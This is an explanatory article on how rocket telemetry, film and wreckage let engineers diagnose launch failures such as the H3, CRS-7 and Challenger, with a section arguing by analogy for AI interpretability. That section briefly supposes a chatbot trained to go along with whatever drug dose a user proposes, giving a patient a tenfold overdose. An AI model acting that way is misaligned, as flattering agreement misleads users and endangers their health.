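# How telemetry lets engineers learn from rocket failures, and what that implies for AI interpretability

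## Why a rocket that explodes can still be explained

Telemetry means measuring conditions on a distant object and sending back the readings, usually by radio. Rocket engineers depend on it because a rocket that fails in flight often ends up in pieces on the sea floor. By then, a record of its pressures, temperatures and vibrations is already on the ground. Engineers use that record, along with any film and wreckage, to work out which part failed and why, then change the design and fly again.

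AI developers have a similar problem. When a model gives dangerous advice or deletes the wrong files, they need to know why before they can correct it. One argument is that they will learn from such failures only if they can observe the inside of the model, much as telemetry lets engineers observe the inside of a rocket. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what telemetry contributes to a rocket investigation.

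On 22 December 2025, the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) launched a navigation satellite, Michibiki No. 5, on an H3, the country's main rocket. The satellite never reached its planned orbit. JAXA's *Launch Failure of the 8th H3 Launch Vehicle* (2025), a statement from the same day, reported that the second-stage engine had failed to start normally for its second burn and had shut down early. Anyone who knew only this would suspect the engine first.

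Readings from the rocket led engineers to look elsewhere. A day later, Jiji Press' *Excessive Fairing Separation Impact Found in H3 Rocket Failure* (2025) reported that JAXA had found an unusually strong shock in the data about 3 minutes 50 seconds after liftoff, when the payload fairing (the shell that protects the satellite during ascent) separated. *Japan lost a 5-ton navigation satellite when it fell off a rocket* (January 2026) reported that pressure in the second stage's hydrogen tank dropped at almost the same moment. A valve kept opening but failed to restore the pressure.

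每经网's *日本通过“H3火箭8号”发射失败最终报告* (2026) reports that JAXA's final report, which a science ministry meeting adopted on 30 July 2026, named the mount under the satellite as the main cause. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), heat during manufacture weakened the glue inside the mount and expanded the air in its honeycomb core, so that layers of carbon fibre and aluminium separated. In the vacuum of high altitude, the trapped air pushed them further apart. The jolt of fairing separation then started a break that spread until the mount buckled and fell toward the fuel tank, which eventually led to the engine stopping.

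### From a tank wall to an engineer's screen

All of this rests on a chain of fairly ordinary devices. The best way to understand it is to follow a single number along it, say the pressure in a fuel tank at a moment when it stands at 350 kilopascals, about three and a half times the pressure of air at sea level. (The figures in this example are invented, but the steps are standard.)

The chain begins with a sensor, a device whose electrical output changes with some physical quantity. Telemetry engineers usually call it a transducer. The Range Commanders Council's *Telemetry Applications Handbook* (2006), a guide for American test ranges, describes a transducer as a converter from one form of energy to another. In the tank wall, a small part of the sensor flexes under pressure, which changes a voltage. If the sensor covers 0 to 500 kilopascals and a conditioning circuit scales its output to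 between 0 and 5 volts, the circuit puts out 3.5 volts at 350 kilopascals.

Many sensors share one transmitter, so a multiplexer connects to each in turn and takes a reading. The stream of readings from one sensor is a channel, and the number of readings per second is that channel's sampling rate. A second circuit turns each voltage into a binary number. Ten binary digits allow 1,024 values, from 0 to 1,023, so on a scale of 0 to 5 volts, 3.5 volts becomes 716, or 1011001100 in binary. Each number has a fixed place in a repeating pattern with numbers from the other channels. The transmitter sends the whole string to the ground over a radio link called the downlink. In one common scheme, the transmitter shifts the frequency of a radio wave slightly up for a one and slightly down for a zero.

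At the ground station, an antenna and receiver recover the ones and zeros, and other equipment uses the fixed pattern to match each number to its channel. A computer then multiplies 716 by 500/1,023 and displays 349.95 kilopascals. The result is a twentieth of a kilopascal low because of rounding, since each step in the ten-digit scale is worth about half a kilopascal. The station also stores the data with the time attached. NASA's *LSP Launch*, a page on the agency's Launch Services Program, lists time-stamped recording and custom display pages among the program's services. Investigators need the time stamps as much as the values, because they can't tell whether the tank lost pressure before or after a shock unless both channels are on the same clock.

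Any device along the way can distort the reading. IBM's *Saturn IB/V Instrument Unit Instrumentation System Description* (1966), a manual for the electronics of NASA's Apollo rockets, describes one way to correct for this. During flight, onboard equipment fed several preset voltages into selected channels. Engineers on the ground compared the values they received with the known voltages and corrected the real readings by the difference.

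If a channel carries ten readings a second, it misses a pressure spike that begins and ends between two readings, and no later correction can recover it. So the Saturn designers transmitted slow and fast signals differently. According to IBM's manual, they switched rapidly between many sensors only for signals that varied fewer than 25 times a second. For vibration and other fast signals, up to 3,000 cycles a second, they used a method that could stay on one sensor for several seconds before moving to the next.

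Large rockets have gained many more channels since then. The Saturn unit transmitted several hundred measurements. *Now comes the SpaceX rocket whodunit* (Borenstein, 2015) reported that SpaceX had more than 3,000 channels of data to search after it lost a Falcon 9 in June 2015.

Radio can also fail when the readings matter most. When one Saturn stage separated from the next, small braking rockets fired and ionised the air around the antennas, which could drown out or block the signal. An onboard tape recorder started just before they fired and later played the missing seconds back through the transmitters. Nobody had to recover the tape, but the rocket had to survive long enough to play it. A flight recorder, like those on airliners, stores measurements that can be read even after a crash, as long as its memory survives the impact and a search team finds it.

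### Measurements, images and wreckage

Telemetry is the richest source of evidence in most rocket investigations, though rarely the only one. Investigators also use images and wreckage, and each of the three can settle questions that the other two don't.

Sensor measurements show conditions inside closed spaces that cameras cannot see, and they let investigators order events to within a fraction of a second. But they exist only where engineers installed a sensor beforehand, and the final readings can be ambiguous. If a pressure reading drops to zero, the tank may have burst, or a wire may have snapped while the tank was still intact. Investigators usually need readings from a nearby sensor to tell which happened.

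A camera needs a line of sight, but engineers don't have to guess beforehand which part in its view will break. On the H3, a rear-facing camera on the upper stage recorded the satellite falling back toward Earth. The pressure and shock readings were consistent with serious damage near the top of the rocket, but the image established that the rocket had lost its satellite before the second stage lit its engine and flew on. An image cannot show the pressure behind a wall or the quality of a glue joint inside a panel.

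Wreckage can reveal faults that almost no rocket carries sensors to detect. Under a microscope, metal that cracked slowly over many loads looks different from metal that snapped in one go, and a recovered bolt may turn out to be the wrong bolt. But fire, impact and seawater cause further damage, so investigators have to work out which damage helped cause the accident. This is one reason to record where each piece lay. NASA's (2006) rules for investigating mishaps require a first team to document the scene with photographs, video, sketches and a debris map before the main investigators take over.

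Sometimes engineers have almost no evidence of any kind, as when NASA lost Mars Polar Lander in 1999 after it sent no telemetry during its descent. In the H3 case, the satellite fell into the Pacific in the same zone as the spent first stage.

### Proximate and root causes

Whether a repair will work depends on which kind of cause the investigation found. The proximate cause is the physical event that led directly to the loss. The root cause is the fault in design, manufacture or organisation that made that event possible.

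Suppose an upper-stage engine stops two minutes early. Engineers work out from the telemetry that a valve stuck shut and no helium reached the fuel tank, so the tank lost pressure and the engine got too little fuel. The stuck valve is the proximate cause. The engineers then take apart a valve from the same batch and find a sticky residue on the seal, left by a cleaning fluid that the factory adopted a year earlier to save money. The root cause is that nobody at the factory had the job of testing new fluids on old parts. If the company only replaces the valve, the next rocket will carry the same residue, perhaps in another valve where it does more harm.

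NASA's rules put an intermediate cause (here, the residue) between the two and reserve "root cause" for organisational factors. The agency has revised the rules since 2006, and a small team was finishing Version E early in 2025, according to *Mishap Program Highlights 2024 Milestones and Improvements* (2025). Many published investigations use the term less strictly. The delamination named in JAXA's final report is a manufacturing fault. Under NASA's 2006 definition it would be an intermediate cause, and investigators would need to ask "why" at least once more. Wayne Hale, a former head of the space shuttle programme, told Borenstein that the rule of thumb is to ask why seven times.

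Investigators can run out of evidence before they have fully explained a failure. Under the 2006 rules, the analysis should continue until it reaches organisational factors "or until data are exhausted". Measurements from the vehicle mostly help with the early steps, tracing the visible loss back to a stuck valve or a broken mount. For later steps, investigators turn to factory records, interviews and ground tests.

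A repair also tests the explanation behind it. JAXA reinforced the mount of the next H3 with resin and launched it on 12 June 2026, partly to check the repair, as 蓝 (2026) reported in *日本发射一枚H3火箭*. If a repaired mount holds on one flight, that is encouraging but weak evidence for the explanation, because mounts of the old kind had also held on earlier flights.

### The argument about AI

The AI models behind current chatbots consist largely of numbers called weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves from then on. The activations are intermediate values the model computes while processing a particular input, so they differ from one question to the next. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activations. The weights are like a rocket's construction, and the activations are like the changing conditions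 inside it during a flight, which telemetry measures.

The argument for carrying the lesson over from rockets to AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers correct a design by finding the causes of its failures.
2. Outward behaviour alone often fits several different causes.
3. Measurements from inside the system can separate those causes.
4. So AI failures will teach developers how to correct their models only if the developers can observe what happens inside them.

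Spaceflight offers decent support for the premise that engineers need to understand a fault's cause to fix it. Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster trouble on both of its uncrewed test flights, and again with astronauts aboard. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, NASA head Jared Isaacman said that the earlier investigations had "stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause", applied a fix, or accepted an unexplained anomaly. The premise does not need to hold in every case. Engineers can sometimes get rid of a fault they never understood by replacing the whole assembly, but they then have little reason to expect that it won't return.

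The H3 illustrates the two premises about evidence. A bad engine and a bad satellite mount could explain an engine shutdown equally well, but within a day readings from inside the rocket had pointed to an excessive shock at fairing separation, minutes into the flight. Tracing the damage to the mount took longer, and the science ministry confirmed poor bonding in the mount as the cause in April 2026, according to 蓝. AI failures can be just as ambiguous. A chatbot might tell a patient to take ten times the right dose of a drug, and the same answer could have different causes. Perhaps its training text contained the wrong figure, in which case the developers need better data. Or perhaps the model can produce the right figure when asked plainly, but training has also taught it to go along with any number a user proposes, in which case better data would not help.

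Even if all three premises are true, they do not fully support the conclusion, because of the word "only". The chatbot's developers could ask the model the question again, once with the patient's suggested number and once without it, and compare the answers. That would do much to separate the two causes without examining any activations. Rocket engineers, by contrast, cannot refly a rocket that has blown up. The conclusion therefore also needs the claim that some important failures would stay ambiguous no matter how many experiments the developers ran on the model's inputs and outputs.

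Observing a model also requires more interpretation than observing a rocket. A rocket's tank pressure is reported in kilopascals by a sensor installed to measure it. Developers can already record every activation in a model they run themselves, but the activations have no units or labels, so even a complete record explains nothing until someone works out what they represent.

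## Choosing what to measure and getting the data off the vehicle

Engineers choose what to measure on a rocket before they know which part will break, and they never have the weight allowance or radio capacity to measure everything. Their choices limit what investigators can learn after a failure, when it is too late to add a sensor.

Engineers usually begin by listing the ways the rocket could fail. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they go through the vehicle part by part and write down how each part could fail and how that would affect the flight. They will probably put a sensor on a valve that could stick and starve an engine of fuel, but probably not on a bracket that looks several times stronger than it needs to be. Leaving out such parts is a weakness of the method, since a part that everyone trusts can still break.

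### Which quantities to measure

Pressure and temperature sensors monitor the fluids in tanks, pipes and combustion chambers. Strain gauges, thin strips whose electrical resistance changes as they stretch, measure the load on the structure beneath them. Accelerometers measure vibration and sudden shocks, and switches on valves show whether the valves are open or closed. The flight computer adds data about its own state, such as the commands it has sent, its supply voltage and its estimate of the rocket's position. These values are easy to record because they are already numbers and need no extra sensor.

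Engineers can easily measure something close to the quantity that matters and miss the quantity itself. One example comes from the investigation of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. A NASA team reviewed the design of the whole vehicle for the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The team's report (1986) describes the vent valves on the shuttle's external tank, which held the fuel and oxygen for the main engines. A valve's position switch could indicate "closed" while the valve was open by up to 0.30 inches (7.6 millimetres), so engineers who relied on it could have missed a leak before launch.

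The team also described gaps in load and temperature measurements. Strain gauges had recorded how the shuttle's wings stretched on earlier flights, but the wings carried no pressure sensors until the mission just before Challenger's last, so engineers had to infer how the air was pushing on them. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, used a computer program to estimate the temperature of their steel skin, but nobody had ever checked the estimates against direct measurements. The missing check became important because Challenger had stood on the pad through an unusually cold night.

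Each extra sensor adds weight, and the cable often weighs more than the sensor. Suppose 700 sensors each need 20 metres of cable at 15 grams a metre. The cable would weigh 210 kilograms, and if it were on the stage that reaches orbit, the rocket could carry 210 kilograms less payload. NASASpaceflight's *Ten years on, Northrop Grumman reflects on changes to Solid Rocket Motors* (2021) describes the same problem on the boosters for NASA's current Moon rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), where more data meant "extra wiring harnesses, extra lines". Leaving instruments out also saves money, which is partly why NASA flew Mars Polar Lander without telemetry for its descent.

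A sensor can even create a new way for a rocket to fail. To measure the pressure inside a booster, engineers need an opening in the casing, and hot gas might escape through it. Another NASA team working for the Presidential Commission listed 22 ways Challenger's booster motor could have failed. One was a failure of the pressure sensor or its port, which the team ruled out early.

### How often to take a reading

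Having chosen a sensor, engineers need to decide how many readings a second to take from it. The sampling theorem sets the minimum. If a signal contains no frequencies above some highest value, a series of readings captures it completely as long as:

sampling rate > 2 × highest frequency

Recording a vibration of 1,000 cycles a second takes more than 2,000 readings a second because, roughly speaking, each upswing and each downswing needs at least one reading.

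If engineers sample more slowly than this, they record a false signal in place of the true one. Suppose a pump shakes 60 times a second and its channel takes 50 readings a second. The pump goes through 1.2 cycles between readings, so each reading catches it a fifth of a cycle further on than the last, and the data look like a vibration of 10 cycles a second. This is called aliasing, and no later analysis of that channel can undo it, because a real vibration of 10 cycles a second could have produced the same numbers. To prevent it, engineers put a filter ahead of the sampling circuit to remove frequencies that are too high for the channel. No filter has a perfectly sharp limit, so they sample somewhat faster than the theorem requires.

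Failures often produce signals that don't meet the theorem's condition. When a metal strut snaps, the jolt contains frequencies far above what a rocket has the bandwidth to transmit. Faster sampling helps engineers narrow down when the jolt happened, but it can't reproduce the jolt exactly.

Measuring vibration therefore produces a great deal of data. For example, a hypothetical rocket might have 3,000 channels, roughly as many as the Falcon 9 that SpaceX lost in June 2015 on CRS-7, a cargo flight to the International Space Station. Each reading is a 16-digit binary number, or 16 bits. The data rate for a group of channels, in bits per second, is the number of channels times the readings per second from each channel times 16.

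| | Slow channels (pressure, temperature and so on) | Vibration channels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of channels | 2,800 | 200 |
| Readings per second on each | 50 | 10,000 |
| Frequencies they can capture | below 25 cycles a second | below 5,000 cycles a second |
| Total data rate | 2.24 million bits a second | 32 million bits a second |
| Share of the radio link | 7% | 93% |
| Readings per channel in 0.893 seconds | about 45 | 8,930 |

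So the vibration channels, 7% of the total, use 93% of the link's capacity. Each one uses as much as 200 slow channels, and engineers could double the sampling rate of every slow channel by dropping 14 vibration channels.

The 0.893 seconds in the table is the time SpaceX found between the first sign of trouble on CRS-7 and the loss of telemetry, as Baylor reported in *NASA's IRT publishes report on SpaceX's CRS-7 failure* (2018). Forty-five readings are enough to see a tank losing pressure over such a period, but they may not be enough to work out what happened first. Suppose one channel measures pressure in an oxygen tank at 80 and 100 milliseconds after the first sign of trouble, another measures pressure in a helium pipe at 92 and 112 milliseconds, and each channel's second reading is lower than its first. The tank could have lost pressure at any time between 80 and 100 milliseconds,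 and the pipe at any time between 92 and 112, so either could have lost pressure first.

Events on CRS-7 came fast enough for this to matter. NASA's *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018), the public summary of an independent review, counts 115 telemetry indications in a failure lasting 800 to 900 milliseconds. That averages one every 7 or 8 milliseconds, while each slow channel in the invented budget takes a reading only every 20 milliseconds. The reviewers built a millisecond-level timeline, as far as the real instruments' sampling rates allowed.

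Vibration channels can also help investigators work out where a failure began, because a shock reaches the nearest sensors first. The shock travels through aluminium at roughly 5,000 metres a second, so it covers only half a metre in the tenth of a millisecond between two vibration readings. Readings 20 milliseconds apart can't show which end of the rocket it came from, because in that time it covers 100 metres, more than the length of a Falcon 9.

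Engineers can send less vibration data by processing it on board. Instead of sending 10,000 raw readings a second, a computer might send the strength of the vibration in 30 frequency bands, ten times a second. That cuts the data rate by 97%, from 160,000 bits a second to 4,800. The summary is good enough to check whether a part shook harder than expected on a normal flight, but it discards the precise timing that investigators would want after an explosion.

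### Why the last readings often go missing

A radio link with plenty of capacity can still fail to deliver data from the final moments of a flight. Part of the reason is latency, the delay between a sensor taking a reading and the ground station receiving it. Some of that delay happens on board, while readings wait in a computer's memory to be sent. If the rocket breaks up before then, those readings are lost.

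Suppose the computer collects readings for 100 milliseconds and then sends them as a packet. If the rocket breaks up just before a packet leaves, the data from the last 11% of a 0.893-second failure never reaches the ground. Each slow channel loses its last five readings. Investigators still have data from the opening moments, which usually matter most for finding the cause, but they may have none from the rupture. On a normal flight, nobody would notice the problem, because every packet would still arrive, a fraction of a second late.

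Delay after transmission is harmless by comparison, because a signal that has left the rocket still arrives even if the rocket explodes before it reaches the ground. Some relay satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes around a quarter of a second to reach one and come back down.

Older telemetry systems send data in a fixed pattern, so readings wait on board for only a short, predictable time. On a computer network, packets from many devices share the same connections and sometimes have to queue. Engineers call such a system non-deterministic because they can't predict exactly when a given packet will leave. A packet's arrival time therefore no longer shows when a sensor took the reading, and investigators have to know exactly where in the chain the system adds its time stamps.

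The CRS-7 reviewers found that SpaceX had adopted this kind of system for Falcon 9 telemetry. According to NASA, the system increased latency, and buffering in the second stage's flight computer led to the loss of "substantial portions of the anomaly data". The reviewers listed this as a general finding, separate from the causes of the accident, and recommended that SpaceX rethink the telemetry architecture and greatly improve its documentation.

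It isn't entirely clear which rocket's data SpaceX lost. NASA's finding describes the network packets as new for "Full Thrust" flights, the next version of the Falcon 9, but CRS-7 flew on the older version 1.1. Baylor reads the finding as a warning that the new version could lose data in a similar failure. Foust (2018), in *NASA Investigation Linked 2015 Falcon 9 Failure to Design Error*, likewise mentions only the "potential for increased latency". But NASA refers to a loss that had already happened, and Foust dates the summary to late 2015, when no Full Thrust rocket had failed. It's more likely that CRS-7 already carried at least part of the new system, though NASA doesn't say so directly.

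The repair is also in doubt. NASA said that SpaceX and the agency had corrected or mitigated all the technical findings for the next launch of a NASA satellite, in January 2016. But that was the last flight of version 1.1, and Baylor considered it unclear whether SpaceX had fixed the telemetry on the Full Thrust version. SpaceX's own statement, which Foust quotes, covers only the credible causes of the accident, and the telemetry problem was not one of them.

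Even if the data leave the computer promptly, the radio signal may not get through. At the frequencies rockets use for telemetry, radio waves travel in roughly straight lines, so the rocket's body can block an antenna on the side facing away from the ground station. Engineers put antennas on several sides to avoid this. If the rocket starts to tumble, the antennas may swing in and out of view and leave gaps in the record.

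Parts of a vehicle with their own power and radio can keep transmitting after the rest is destroyed. When the CRS-7 rocket broke up, its Dragon cargo capsule separated intact and stayed in radio contact until it dropped below the horizon. Baylor reports that SpaceX later changed the software so future capsules could open their parachutes after such an accident.

Spacecraft returning from orbit face another obstacle. They heat the air so much that electrons break free from their atoms, producing a plasma. A dense enough plasma blocks radio waves below a cutoff frequency, which depends on the number of free electrons:

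cutoff frequency in hertz ≈ 9 × √(free electrons per cubic metre)

A plasma with 6 × 10¹⁶ electrons per cubic metre blocks signals below about 2.2 gigahertz, which is close to the frequency of many telemetry transmitters. A 14-gigahertz signal would get through. Blocking it would require a plasma about 40 times as dense, because the required density rises with the square of the frequency.

### Ground stations, relay satellites and recorders

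Ordinary terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite communications network, transmit at about 14 gigahertz, which helps during re-entry. They also send their signals upward, away from the hottest plasma. SpaceX used Starlink on a test flight of Starship, its largest rocket, in March 2024. According to Aerospace America, the ship is so large that it leaves a wake in the atmosphere, and the hope was that a signal might pass through the wake. Viewers watched 2 minutes and 20 seconds of live video from inside the plasma. The video stopped at an altitude of 75 kilometres, but SpaceX kept receiving some telemetry down to 65 kilometres before it lost the ship.

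The video is good evidence that a relay satellite can keep a large ship in contact through much of a re-entry. Starlink's contribution to the last of the telemetry is less clear, because SpaceX was also using ground stations along the route and NASA's Tracking and Data Relay Satellites, as Gizmodo reported. By its 13th flight, in July 2026, Starship could still transmit after landing in the Indian Ocean. DW quoted SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that the ship was intact, afloat and "transmitting telemetry".

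Relay satellites are especially useful over oceans, where there are few ground stations. A ground station is simpler to reach, but only while the rocket is above the station's horizon. Both require the vehicle to have power and a working antenna.

A flight recorder doesn't need a radio link, and it can store much more vibration data than most links can carry. But it is useful only if someone finds it, as searchers found Columbia's in 2003, and if the final readings reach permanent memory before the power fails.

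NASA ran into that last problem on Ares I-X, an uncrewed test in October 2009 of a rocket intended to carry astronauts. The vehicle transmitted data by radio and also stored them on a recorder in the first stage, which came down in the Atlantic. NASA recovered the recorder, but about 7% of its data were missing, all from the last 90 seconds. According to NASA's *Ares I-X Flight Test Results* (2010), the recorder held new readings in temporary memory before writing them to permanent memory, and engineers suspected that it had lost power at splashdown before saving some of them. When they abruptly cut the power in ground tests, they lost as much as 37% of the data from the last 100 seconds in some runs. The manufacturer also reproduced the fault and planned to buy its memory drives from another supplier.

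The buffering on the Falcon 9 had much the same weakness. Both vehicles held readings in temporary memory, even though they could lose power at any moment. Ares I-X lost its data at the end of a largely successful flight, so the loss did little harm. In an explosion, a similar gap could cover the whole failure.

Some vehicles can't use a recorder because nobody will retrieve it. Shuttle boosters came down by parachute and ships towed them back to port, but NASA lets the SLS boosters sink. NASASpaceflight reports that all the SLS boosters' data have to reach the ground during the flight, including readings from the many extra sensors engineers fitted for the first mission, Artemis 1.

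### Sensors that fly only on test flights

Those extra sensors are development flight instrumentation. They help engineers find out how a new design behaves, for example how much it bends in the wind or how hot its skin gets. A rocket also carries operational instrumentation, which controllers need on every flight to operate the vehicle and check its condition. Once the design has flown a few times, much of the information from the development sensors seems less urgent, and removing them saves weight and work.

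Most of the instrumentation on Ares I-X consisted of development sensors. NASA counted 901 development measurements from 716 sensors, compared with 292 operational measurements. Only 13 of the development measurements produced no data. Before the launch, Clark (2009) wrote in *Ares 1-X test flight an engineer's delight* that designers would have many terabytes to sift through from the six-minute flight. But all 1,193 measurements, even at 10,000 readings a second each, would have filled less than 9 gigabytes, so the estimate presumably included video or processed copies of the data.

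NASA learned from the readings that pressure oscillations in the motor, which engineers had feared would shake the crew, peaked at about a third of the predicted level in one case and half in another. But the noise on the outside of the dummy crew module at supersonic speed was up to 11 decibels higher than predicted, which means the pressure fluctuations were up to about three and a half times as large. Wind-tunnel tests had missed this. Some sensors worked less well. An air-data probe on the nose gave flawed readings, probably because rain got in after a ground crew had removed its cover for an earlier launch attempt.

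The shuttle's boosters show what engineers lose without such sensors. NASA had flown development instruments on the booster motors during the test phase, and the team that reviewed the design for the Presidential Commission found that the instruments had worked satisfactorily. On Challenger's last flight, hot gas leaked through a joint between two of a booster's steel segments, and the review team concluded that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol had properly understood how the joints worked. The commission's panel suggested adding new sensors before flights resumed, to measure how the boosters bent and what happened at the joints.

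The pressure readings from Challenger's boosters were little help in detecting the leak early. Film shows smoke near the joint on the right booster 0.678 seconds after ignition. Five seconds later, according to the Presidential Commission's booster investigators, the pressure inside the motor was still within the normal range. It began to diverge from the left booster's only at 60.004 seconds, more than a second after a camera had recorded flame. By 73.124 seconds the difference was 19 pounds per square inch (about 131 kilopascals). A small leak barely changes the pressure in such a large motor, but a sensor at the joint might have detected it almost at once. Detecting the leak during the flight would not have saved the crew, because nobody could shut down a solid-fuel booster after ignition. But sensors on earlier flights could have shown engineers how the joints moved under real loads.

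The review team advised that any new version of the motor would need additional instruments in flight to verify it. NASA fitted development sensors to the redesigned boosters but removed them starting with the fourth flight, in May 1989. After a launch in January 1990, the manufacturer's engineers rated the motors' overall performance as excellent, but without the sensors they could no longer verify that the ignition interval and the rate of pressure rise met the specification.

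## Using cameras and recovered wreckage

The leak in Challenger's booster is visible on film 59 seconds before it appears in the pressure readings. NASA had 108 film cameras and 69 television cameras at the launch site, and its analysts later examined about 13 million frames, including some from earlier flights. Their report for the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described the photographs as "primary" evidence in this case rather than a backup for the instruments.

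Investigators were lucky that the leak was on the outside of the vehicle and the sky was clear. The analysts thought that if the launch had been at night or under low cloud, investigators would have needed much longer and might never have understood the accident as well. The analysts wanted NASA to launch only in good visibility until the repairs were proven.

### Frame rate, exposure and clocks

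A camera takes samples, as a telemetry channel does, so its frame rate limits how precisely it can time an event. The fastest cameras used for Challenger's timeline took 400 frames a second, or one every 2.5 milliseconds. They shot on narrow 16-millimetre film, which the analysts found hard to use for anything beyond timing events and picking out large features. Cameras with 35- and 70-millimetre film gave much sharper pictures, but at only 20 to 96 frames a second. Investigators sometimes had to take the time of an event from one camera and its position from another.

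A slow frame rate can also produce aliasing. When flame first appeared on Challenger's booster, it flickered. To measure the flicker, analysts took a frame without any flame and subtracted it from each of the next 39, which left only the flame. Its brightness peaked about every fourth frame. The camera took 40 frames a second, so they estimated that the flame flickered about 10 times a second. But at that frame rate, a flame flickering 30 times a second could have produced the same pattern.

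Film records only a limited range of brightness. An exposure that shows a rocket's structure turns the exhaust into a white blot, while one that suits the exhaust makes the rocket almost disappear. One camera filmed Challenger from nearly straight behind with an exposure chosen for the exhaust, so the abnormal flame is clear but the shuttle is hard to make out. Other films lost detail in the shadows, where the smoke was, and in the brightest parts of the flame.

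To compare film with telemetry, investigators also need to know when the camera took each frame. Some of NASA's cameras marked the time on the film and others didn't, which left the timing of an event uncertain by up to two frames in one direction and one in the other. Some of the video had no timing at all. The analysts reported that investigators had sometimes built scenarios on misidentified frames, and they recommended putting a frame number and a standard time on every frame.

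Cameras on the rocket avoid haze and distance and can see places that no ground camera can, but the radio link limits how much video they can send. Uncompressed high-definition video, with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels per frame, 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second, takes about 1.5 billion bits a second, more than 40 times the capacity of the 3,000-channel telemetry link in the earlier example. Engineers therefore compress the video, usually by sending a complete picture only occasionally and just the changes in between, so one lost packet can spoil many frames. The compression equipment also holds frames briefly in memory, so an explosion can destroy the last ones before they are sent, as it can with buffered telemetry.

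### Locating a leak that no camera could see

A single camera shows the direction of an event but not its distance. With a second camera in a known position, analysts can draw a line from each camera toward the event and see where the lines cross. They can also compare the image with a computer drawing of the vehicle as it would look from the camera's position.

Challenger's analysts needed several cameras because the smoke came from the narrow space between the right booster and the external tank, where no working camera had a direct view. Using film from five camera locations, they worked out that the smoke started near the booster's lowest field joint (one that crews assemble at the launch site), between 270 and 310 degrees around its circumference. They also ruled out a leak from a small test port at the bottom of the joint, since smoke from there would have looked quite different in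 film from two of the cameras.

Nine cameras on the launch platform produced no usable film, including two that pointed toward the joint from the north and should have had a much better view. Because of launch delays, the film had sat loaded for about 72 hours, three times longer than usual, in a constant flow of dry nitrogen. The air outside was below freezing in the early hours before launch. The analysts thought the film had probably become brittle and jammed or torn as the cameras got up to speed. They weren't certain, partly because the cameras on the launch tower, which should have had worse conditions, all worked. Without the direct views, the analysts had to do a great deal of extra work to find the source of the smoke and convince other investigators they were right.

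The flame was easier to locate. It appeared on a camera to the north almost a second before it was visible from one to the south. Analysts first had to rule out a reflection of the boosters' normal exhaust. The National Photographic Interpretation Center, a US intelligence organisation, used a computer model to predict where such reflections would appear. The bright spots in those places stayed equally bright from frame to frame, while the flame grew. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory placed the flame 1,488 inches along the booster's coordinate scale, about 3.5 inches (9 centimetres) from the joint. Each pixel in its image covered about 4 inches, so the estimate could hardly have been closer.

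The photo team combined film and telemetry in one timeline. The last column shows the time between frames or readings, which is a rough guide to how precisely the team could time each event.

| Seconds after booster ignition | Event | Evidence | Seconds between frames or readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.678 | Dark smoke appears near the joint | Film | 0.010 |
| 3.375 | Last visible smoke | Film | 0.010 |
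| 58.788 | Flame appears near the joint | Film | 0.025 |
| 60.004 | Pressure in the right booster diverges from the left | Telemetry | 0.080 |
| 64.660 | Flame changes shape as hydrogen leaks from the external tank | Film | 0.022 |
| 66.764 | Pressure in the hydrogen tank departs from normal | Telemetry | 0.200 |
| 72.201 | Right booster starts to move separately from the rest | Telemetry | 0.200 |
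| 73.124 | Hydrogen tank fails | Film | 0.022 |
| 73.618 | Last valid reading | Telemetry | 0.010 |
| 74.130 | Radio signal ends | Ground receivers | continuous |

Film showed both leaks before telemetry did. The smoke appeared 59 seconds before the booster's pressure diverged, and the flame appeared 1.2 seconds before. The hydrogen tank leak appeared on film 2.1 seconds before it appeared in telemetry. These gaps are all many times larger than the timing errors, so the order is secure. Telemetry gave clearer evidence of the booster's movement, which motion sensors detected at 72.201 seconds. The film was ambiguous: an Air Force laboratory measured a rotation of about 4 degrees at 72.636 seconds, but two analyses at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory found no relative motion in slightly later frames.

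The telemetry became garbled before it stopped, most likely because the signal had to pass through a growing cloud of gas. NASA's computers normally checked for damaged data and discarded it, so engineers replayed the ground station's tape with those checks turned off. The last 0.47 seconds contained about 47 blocks of data, each a hundredth of a second long. The engineers recovered 19 of them, nine by hand. Investigators had only film and wreckage to show what happened after the telemetry stopped.

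Salvage crews later raised the part of the right booster that contained the failed joint. It had a hole burned through it from 294 to 316 degrees, roughly 70 centimetres of the circumference of a booster about 3.7 metres across. Using only the film, the analysts had placed the smoke between 270 and 310 degrees and the flame at 315, give or take 10. The hole overlaps both ranges, which strongly confirms their analysis because errors in reading the film could not have affected where the steel burned.

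The recovered steel also corrected a false impression of the hole in the right booster. After the breakup, the booster flew on by itself for more than half a minute with flame streaming from its side. Air flowing past the booster spread the flame out, so that it seemed from some angles to come from a hole running most of the way round the casing, and from others to come from a long split. Investigators also reported a possible second leak at about 80 seconds, which turned out to be light reflecting off the remains of the booster's parachute.

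A preflight photograph of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joint caused a similar scare. It showed a dark band that thickened by about 0.015 inches (0.4 millimetres), as if a ring had a defect. The analysts enhanced the original negative and found that the band was the shadow of uneven grease. They then cut a defect of the suspected size into an O-ring, greased it and photographed it the same way. The cut was obvious without any enhancement, so the real ring almost certainly had no such defect.

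Film can also fail to show a fault. The team reviewed the launch films of seven earlier missions on which hot gas had damaged the booster seals and found no abnormal smoke on any of them.

### Tourists' videos of Starship

Private citizens and news organisations gave NASA their own films of Challenger. Nearly 40 years later, SpaceX relied on bystanders to help locate debris after a Starship broke up on the programme's seventh test flight on 16 January 2025. Telemetry showed several engines shutting down unexpectedly (Michigan Public, 2025). SpaceX then lost telemetry from the ship about eight and a half minutes into the flight, and believed that a fire had developed in its rear section (Via Satellite, 2025). The telemetry could not show where the pieces went after the ship broke up.

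People on cruise ships and beaches had filmed many of the pieces. Vogell and Philip (2026), in *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*, describe a report that SpaceX gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) two weeks after the accident. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the report through a freedom of information request. SpaceX used videos from Disney and Royal Caribbean ships and from a Club Med resort to help count and track the debris, and mapped where people had filmed them.

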